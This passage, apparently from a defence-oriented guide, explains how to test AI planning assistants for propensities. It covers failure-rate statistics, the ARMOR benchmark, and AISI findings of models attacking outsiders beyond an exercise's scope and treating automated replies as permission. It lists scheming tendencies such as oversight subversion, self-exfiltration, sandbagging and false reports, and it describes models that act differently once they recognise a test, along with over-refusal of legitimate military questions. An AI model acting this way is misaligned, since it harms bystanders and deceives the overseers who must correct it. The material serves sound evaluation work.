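Suppose the team runs 100 scenarios five times each and finds false reports in 150 of the 500 runs. The rate is 30 per cent, with a Wilson interval of about 26 to 34 per cent.

That range is too narrow, because five runs of one scenario resemble each other more than runs of five different scenarios do. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, the 500 runs give about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the range widens to between 24 and 37 per cent. Running 500 scenarios once each would give a better estimate of the overall rate from the same number of runs, but would not show how much the assistant varies within a scenario.

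The team should also report the rate for each kind of scenario. An average of 30 per cent could come from 5 per cent with a patient officer and 55 per cent with a hurried one. A headquarters that knew this could tell staff to telephone the engineers when short of time, although that is when staff are least likely to call.

### What a clean record is worth

Now suppose that the team adds a warning to the assistant's instructions, repeats the test and finds no false reports. The true rate could be zero, or merely too low to have shown up. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

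(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 clean runs put the upper limit on the rate at about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If staff across the ministry use the assistant 10,000 times a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about ten events a day.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate | Events a day that the limit allows at 10,000 uses |
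|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The team would need about 11 million clean runs to bring the limit down to one event a year. The limit also depends on the runs being independent. If the 3,000 runs were 600 scenarios repeated five times each, and the repeats always gave the same result, the limit would be 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5 per cent, which allows 50 events a day.

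The team can get a much tighter limit by testing only the dangerous situation, a failed search. Searches fail in 2 per cent of the convoy assistant's requests, so 10,000 requests a day include about 200 failed searches. If the team makes the search fail in all 3,000 runs and finds no false reports, the 0.1 per cent limit applies to those 200 requests alone. The limit is then 0.2 false reports a day, or one every five days. In 3,000 ordinary requests, only about 60 searches would have failed.

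This gain depends on the 2 per cent figure, which comes from peacetime. If an enemy jams the network and half the searches fail, the same limit allows five events a day. Jamming might also change the model's behaviour, for instance by making searches fail halfway and return partial records, which the team never tested.

The rule of three assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real use, but nobody can sample a war that has not happened. Paragraph 175 requires staff to understand and mitigate this difference between testing and real use, and extra runs cannot remove it. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution about its own tests to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

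A team that has to demonstrate safe behaviour under paragraph 171 should therefore accompany a result such as "no failures in 3,000 runs" with the upper limit on the failure rate, the conditions it tested, the expected number of uses and the most likely ways real use will differ from the tests.

### A military test of knowledge

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), presented at a military conference in Bath in May 2026, describes the military test most obviously relevant to a planning assistant. The test has 519 multiple-choice questions on the American law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, and does not measure propensity. The paper reports testing 21 models, but its table of average scores lists 20, with averages from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent.

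One multiple-choice question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks for the main constraint on it. The correct option is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. A model that chooses this option can recognise the rule of proportionality when it appears beside two wrong answers. A propensity test would check whether the model applies the rule while drafting a strike plan when nobody has mentioned civilians. Drinkall's simulated wars come closer to testing this, because the models chose the targets themselves.

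The difference is especially clear in ARMOR's category on false and accurate reporting. In one published example, the question is how an ethics official should respond to a request about a general's financial disclosure, and the correct answer is to respond promptly. The convoy assistant could answer every question in this category correctly and still write "Load limits checked" after a failed search.

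ARMOR does measure one tendency, how often a model refuses to answer a legitimate military question. Refusals were rare, but some models refused questions about weapons control, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety training. The measure is imprecise because Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some refusals may have been answers in the wrong format.

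High scores are still useful, because a model that does not know a rule can follow it only by luck. A poor score is therefore a good reason to reject a model for planning work. A British team would need questions based on British rules, and could then turn some of those questions into scenarios in which following the rule makes the commander's task harder.

### AISI's rates of out-of-scope actions

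AISI has measured a tendency directly. In September, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* on OpenAI models working through simulated security exercises that involved no real systems. Each exercise defined which systems the model could attack, and the researchers counted how often it went beyond that scope. The most serious action they counted was an attack on outsiders with no connection to the exercise. They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's safeguards against such attacks switched off.

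GPT-6 Astra took the most serious action in 29 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 per cent. GPT-5.5, which Järviniemi and colleagues tested on fewer scenarios, never did. By November, they had results for eight models.

| Model | Developer | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 29% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | – | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 6% | 7% |
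| Opus 5 | Anthropic | – | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | 0% |

The rates vary far more between models than between the two reports. They are probably lower bounds for this test, because some runs ended before the model finished what it was attempting. The rates of zero also need upper limits. If Opus 5.5's zero came from 500 runs, it would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6 per cent, or higher if repeats of the same scenario tend to give the same result.

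Souly and colleagues also tested a remedy. In the ten scenarios that had most often drawn out the behaviour, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, it attacked them in 4 of 49. A headquarters that tried the added sentence only a few times could easily have seen no attacks and concluded that it had solved the problem.

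In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission to take a particular action in 82 per cent of runs, while the older OpenAI models never asked. The only reply GPT-6 Astra received was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission. A headquarters that sets up an agent to run overnight should therefore check what reply the agent gets when nobody is there.

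These rates come from difficult exercises that the researchers designed to draw out the behaviour, so they are not estimates of how often the models misbehave in ordinary work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, describes a much larger set of simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about 0.06 per cent, a rate so low that a test of 3,000 tasks would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 flags. Astra therefore looked safer than Sol in these tasks but much more dangerous in the exercises. The two tests counted different behaviour, and a buyer who had seen only one of them might have chosen the wrong model for the job.

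There is also some evidence from outside simulation. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in its own security tests had acted beyond the permitted scope on the real internet. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These counts include less serious actions than those in the table, so the percentages are not comparable with the table's, but Mythos 5 again had a much higher rate than Sol. This makes it harder to dismiss the simulated results as a product of the simulation.

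### The tendencies that Apollo Research wants tested

A military buyer might worry about more than scope. In October 2025, Pistillo and Stix proposed a longer list of tendencies for American defence and intelligence agencies in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*. They wrote for Apollo Research, which tests models for "scheming", or pursuing unintended goals while hiding those goals or the model's abilities. The table pairs each tendency on their list with an invented example for a planning assistant.

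| Tendency | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | It switches off the log of its searches |
| Self-exfiltration | It tries to copy itself to a server outside the headquarters |
| Sandbagging | It deliberately does badly in a test, so staff underestimate its abilities |
| Sabotage | It plans a slow route for a convoy that it should hurry |
| Covert whistleblowing | It sends the plan to a journalist without telling the user |
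| Reward hacking | It recommends whatever route gets the best score, safe or not |
| Covert privilege escalation | It uses another officer's password to open a restricted database |
| Intentional lying | It reports a check that it has a record of failing |

Pistillo and Stix base the list on two existing American principles. The first is reliability, which a US defence testing guidebook defines partly as the ability to "dependably not do undesirable things". This wording gives American testers a more direct reason to count unwanted behaviour than the phrase "appropriately understood" gives British testers. The second is governability, the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A model that hides its behaviour undermines both, because staff will not know that they need to correct it or switch it off.

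They add a reason particularly relevant to armed forces, which is that a model can follow its developer's intentions and still work against its user. For example, a model trained to protect privacy may resist an intelligence agency's requests to collect information. The Ministry of Defence would face the same difficulty with an American model.

Apollo earns its income from this kind of evaluation, and Pistillo and Stix accept that scheming by current models may not pose an imminent danger. Some of the eight tendencies also matter little for some systems. For example, an assistant with no connection outside its own network cannot copy itself outside that network. But the last two could cause harm in an ordinary planning tool today. The word "intentional" is a problem for testers, because they can observe a false report but not an intention.

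Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model is reliable. They compare their proposal to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone.

### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be under test. They may then behave differently, which would make a propensity test less useful.

A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid, which could make the test overstate the danger. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave unusually well, which could make the test understate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both effects. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent attack rate hard to interpret. Mythos 5, which had the highest attack rate, considered the possibility of a conduct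 test in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic's later models raised this possibility much more often and attacked much less. The researchers could not tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. AISI placed an agent in an isolated computing environment and took some countermeasures, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one staff member.

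The rule of three can be much less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of all other cases, has about a 74 per cent chance of a clean record in 3,000 test runs (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). After a clean record, the team would report an upper limit of ten events a day at 10,000 uses, while the real number would be about 100.

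Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has recognised the simulation. This seems right for a planning assistant. Officers regularly train on simulated battles, and an assistant that invents load limits whenever it detects an exercise would undermine that training. It might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the simulation deserves more suspicion.

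A headquarters has some advantages over a research institute here. During an exercise, it can insert failed searches into the assistant's ordinary work, with real documents and real users, so the test closely resembles normal use. If the supplier provides the model's written reasoning, the team can also compare how the model behaves when its reasoning mentions a test and when it does not. A large difference would be a warning, although the model may notice a test without mentioning it.

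### What behaviour cannot show

Disguising the tests better reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no test of behaviour can establish that a model has no hidden aim. A model that conceals an aim throughout testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. More runs do not help, because both models would pass them all.

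Their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that tests of behaviour are often adequate for showing that a model has an ability, or for limiting a well-defined fault such as demographic bias. They object to using such tests to claim that something dangerous is absent. A test can support the claim that the assistant made no false reports in 3,000 failed searches of these kinds, but not the claim that it will never deceive us.

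Seth and Sankarapu argue that the ways aircraft fail are comparatively well known, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. This is their answer to the objection that airlines also rely on tests and arguments that can never prove safety. Nobody has established comparable limits for an advanced language model.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method, the linear probe, is a simple statistical test for patterns in the model's internal calculations. In work they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. At 10,000 uses a day, that error rate would still produce about 100 false alarms. Probes also require access to the model's internal workings, which a brigade that buys a commercial assistant will almost never have. Seth and Sankarapu admit that such methods are still immature and could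 create false confidence of their own.

For a planning assistant, a more practical reply to the hidden-aims objection is to make the model's aims matter less, as the automatic status line on each plan does. Seth and Sankarapu point out that such controls limit the harm without showing what the model is like, but a risk owner usually needs to know about the harm. The objection becomes more serious as the ministry gives a model more tools and less supervision, because that leaves fewer places to put such controls.

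### Cost and age

The cost of testing depends mostly on the length of the task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives figures for a very long task, breaking into a simulated company network. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 3,000 runs would cost between about $500,000 and $1.3 million, which is too much for a brigade.

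A convoy plan takes minutes to produce. If each run costs 20 pence, 3,000 runs cost £600, and the main expense is the staff time to write and check the scenarios. Several headquarters could share that work. AISI has published a tool that stops test runs once the estimate is precise enough, so testers can spend their money on the uncertain cases. A small test can be enough to detect a common fault. If the assistant hides 30 per cent of failed searches, the chance that 20 independent runs with a failed search would all miss this is less than one in a thousand (0.7²⁰).

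Tests also go out of date. AISI spent five months building the simulated network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts.

That was a test of ability, which stops being informative once every new model passes it. The rate measured in a propensity test no longer applies when a supplier replaces the model, but the team can rerun the same scenarios, as AISI did on a growing list of models between September and November. The scenarios become less useful if a developer trains on them or models learn to recognise them, so the ministry would need to keep some private and regularly write new ones.

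Scenarios also tend to come from failures people have already seen, and AISI based its test on earlier incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes the institute's view that spotting failures that have not occurred in earlier models "remains an urgent and open technical question". The convoy team would know to test for a failed bridge search because it had already imagined one. To find faults it had not imagined, it would still need officers who read the plans closely and report anything odd.
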